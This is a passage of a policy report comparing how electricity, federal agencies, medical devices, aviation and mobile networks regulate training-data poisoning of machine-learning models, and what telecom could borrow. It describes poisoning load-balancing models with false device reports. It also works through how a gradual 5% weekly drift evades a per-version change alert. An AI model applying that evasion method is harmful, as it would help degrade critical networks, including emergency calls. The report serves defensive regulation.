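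Controlling changes to the model is a separate matter from protecting the server. Under CIP-010-4, in effect since October 2022, utilities must record the software on their more important systems and authorise changes to it. Before they install commercial or open-source software, they must verify its source and integrity if the supplier offers a way to do so. They must also record custom software but don't have to verify it, and a model that a utility trained itself is custom software at most.

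A utility could instead treat the model's weights as data, in which case retraining might not count as a change. It would have a motive to do so, because if the weights are software and the model retrains every night, the utility has to document 365 changes a year, and an auditor could treat each missing record as a violation. NERC describes the risk of penalties as substantial for utilities considering new technology.

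The rules do even less about false training data. Home solar panels and smart thermostats affect demand, but the CIP standards generally don't cover household equipment. Someone who controlled enough of these devices could distort a demand forecast, much as the modified handsets distort the stadium model.

Recent publications on AI in the grid haven't closed these gaps. NERC's *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, written for the US Department of Energy, focuses on AI's benefits for reliability. Inside Privacy's *NIST publishes preliminary draft of cybersecurity framework profile for artificial intelligence* reports that NIST, the US standards institute, has drafted a profile on AI and cybersecurity that mentions power grids balancing loads. But utilities can choose whether to use the profile.

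### NIST's control overlays

NIST also maintains a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, which US federal agencies must use and many companies adopt voluntarily. An overlay adapts controls from the catalogue to one kind of system. In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, the kind that load balancing uses.

The outline addresses the question CIP-010-4 leaves open by telling organisations to consider models, data and training pipelines as part of the recorded configuration. It warns that a small configuration change could greatly alter a model's behaviour. It also recommends a vulnerability scan after any significant change to the model or its pipeline, and automated monitoring that can identify poisoning attempts.

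But NIST doesn't change the wording of any requirement. It adds explanatory discussion to all 11 controls in the outline's summary table and suggests a schedule for one. Organisations adapt the controls and apply them as needed. They also choose the quality targets a model must meet before deployment, so an agency could set a target that doesn't cover false data.

NIST planned to release a full draft for public comment by June 2026. In October, its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed the January outline as the latest version. The new title follows an executive order directing agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI".

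### What sets mobile networks apart

The table puts the four questions to each sector, with telecom in the last row.

| Sector | Who states the requirement | How specific it is on poisoning | Who produces the evidence | Who checks before use, and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (US) | Congress in general terms, the FDA in guidance | names the attack and possible defences, but no limit on damage | manufacturer | the FDA before sale; manufacturer afterwards, with reports of harm to the FDA |
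| Aviation (EU) | EASA, with help from industry standards | still in development, with more evidence for more dangerous failures | company that designs the aircraft or equipment | EASA, for the original design and for significant changes |
| Electricity (North America) | NERC | silent | utility | the utility before use; outside auditors afterwards |
| US federal agencies | NIST's catalogue | names the attack in draft discussion text | agency and its suppliers | the agency itself, before and after |
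| Mobile networks | 3GPP and GSMA for products, national law for operators | silent in 3GPP's product tests, general in law | vendor for products, operator for the network | a laboratory if the buyer or the law requires it; the operator and regulator afterwards |

Electricity is the closest of these sectors to telecom, because the company that runs the infrastructure carries most of the legal duty and buys products that no regulator has approved. It also shows that compulsory standards don't solve the problem by themselves. NERC can impose large penalties, but a utility can meet the CIP standards without ever looking for poisoned data.

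The FDA can refuse a product, which helps to explain why manufacturers answer the questions in its non-binding guidance. EASA can also withhold approval until somebody works out how to assess a model, so a late standard in aviation delays the technology. Mobile operators already use machine learning, and they will run it without a standard until one arrives. India's compulsory telecom certification comes closest to the FDA's power, but it would first need a test for models.

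Retraining makes regulatory approval much harder in telecom. The X-ray manufacturer in the example produces four versions a year and sends the same ones to every hospital. If a network vendor has 40 customers and each retrains weekly on its own subscribers' reports, the vendor's software produces 2,080 different models a year. A regulator could review the vendor's software, but not every model.

The number of suppliers also matters. In medicine and aviation, one company applies for approval and is responsible for the parts it buys from others. In an open mobile network, no vendor applies for approval of the whole network. The operator is the obvious company to take that role, but it may not have seen how any of the models were trained.

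### What networks could borrow

The change control plan looks like the most useful arrangement to copy. The vendor and operator could agree on which data a load-balancing model may learn from, which tests it must pass and how far it may change before an engineer has to approve the change.

Suppose the plan stops any new version that changes a cell's estimated reception by more than 10%. In the stadium, false ratings raised the estimate from 40 to 100 in one step, so the software would keep the old model and alert the operator. But an attacker who raised the estimate by only 5% at each weekly retraining could take it from 40 to about 72 in 12 weeks without an alert. The plan should also compare each version with the last one an engineer approved. If it allowed a change of at most 25% from that version, the software would stop the attack in the fifth week, when the estimate reached 51.

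These limits would also stop legitimate changes, such as those caused by a new antenna. In a network of 10,000 cells, even if only 1% triggered false alerts, engineers would have to examine 100 cases after each retraining. An operator would have to set the limits from its own records.

Telecom standards could also copy aviation's practice of requiring more where failure is worse. A model that drafts a monthly capacity report hardly needs the voting defence with its 250 models, but one that can leave a full stadium unable to make emergency calls might. 3GPP would have to define the severity levels, but it wouldn't have to choose an algorithm. The FDA's question about where a pre-trained model came from would fit into GSMA's vendor audits. NIST's sentence about treating models as part of the configuration could settle whether 3GPP's software tests apply to models.

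Freezing models would work badly in mobile networks, because traffic changes when a new housing estate opens or a football season starts. An operator could freeze a load-balancing model for a few months, but its predictions would gradually get worse. The FDA's reliance on a fixed test set would also transfer badly. Doctors can often confirm with a biopsy whether an X-ray showed a tumour, but nobody can confirm which cell would have been best for a crowd, because moving the phones changes the load on every cell nearby.
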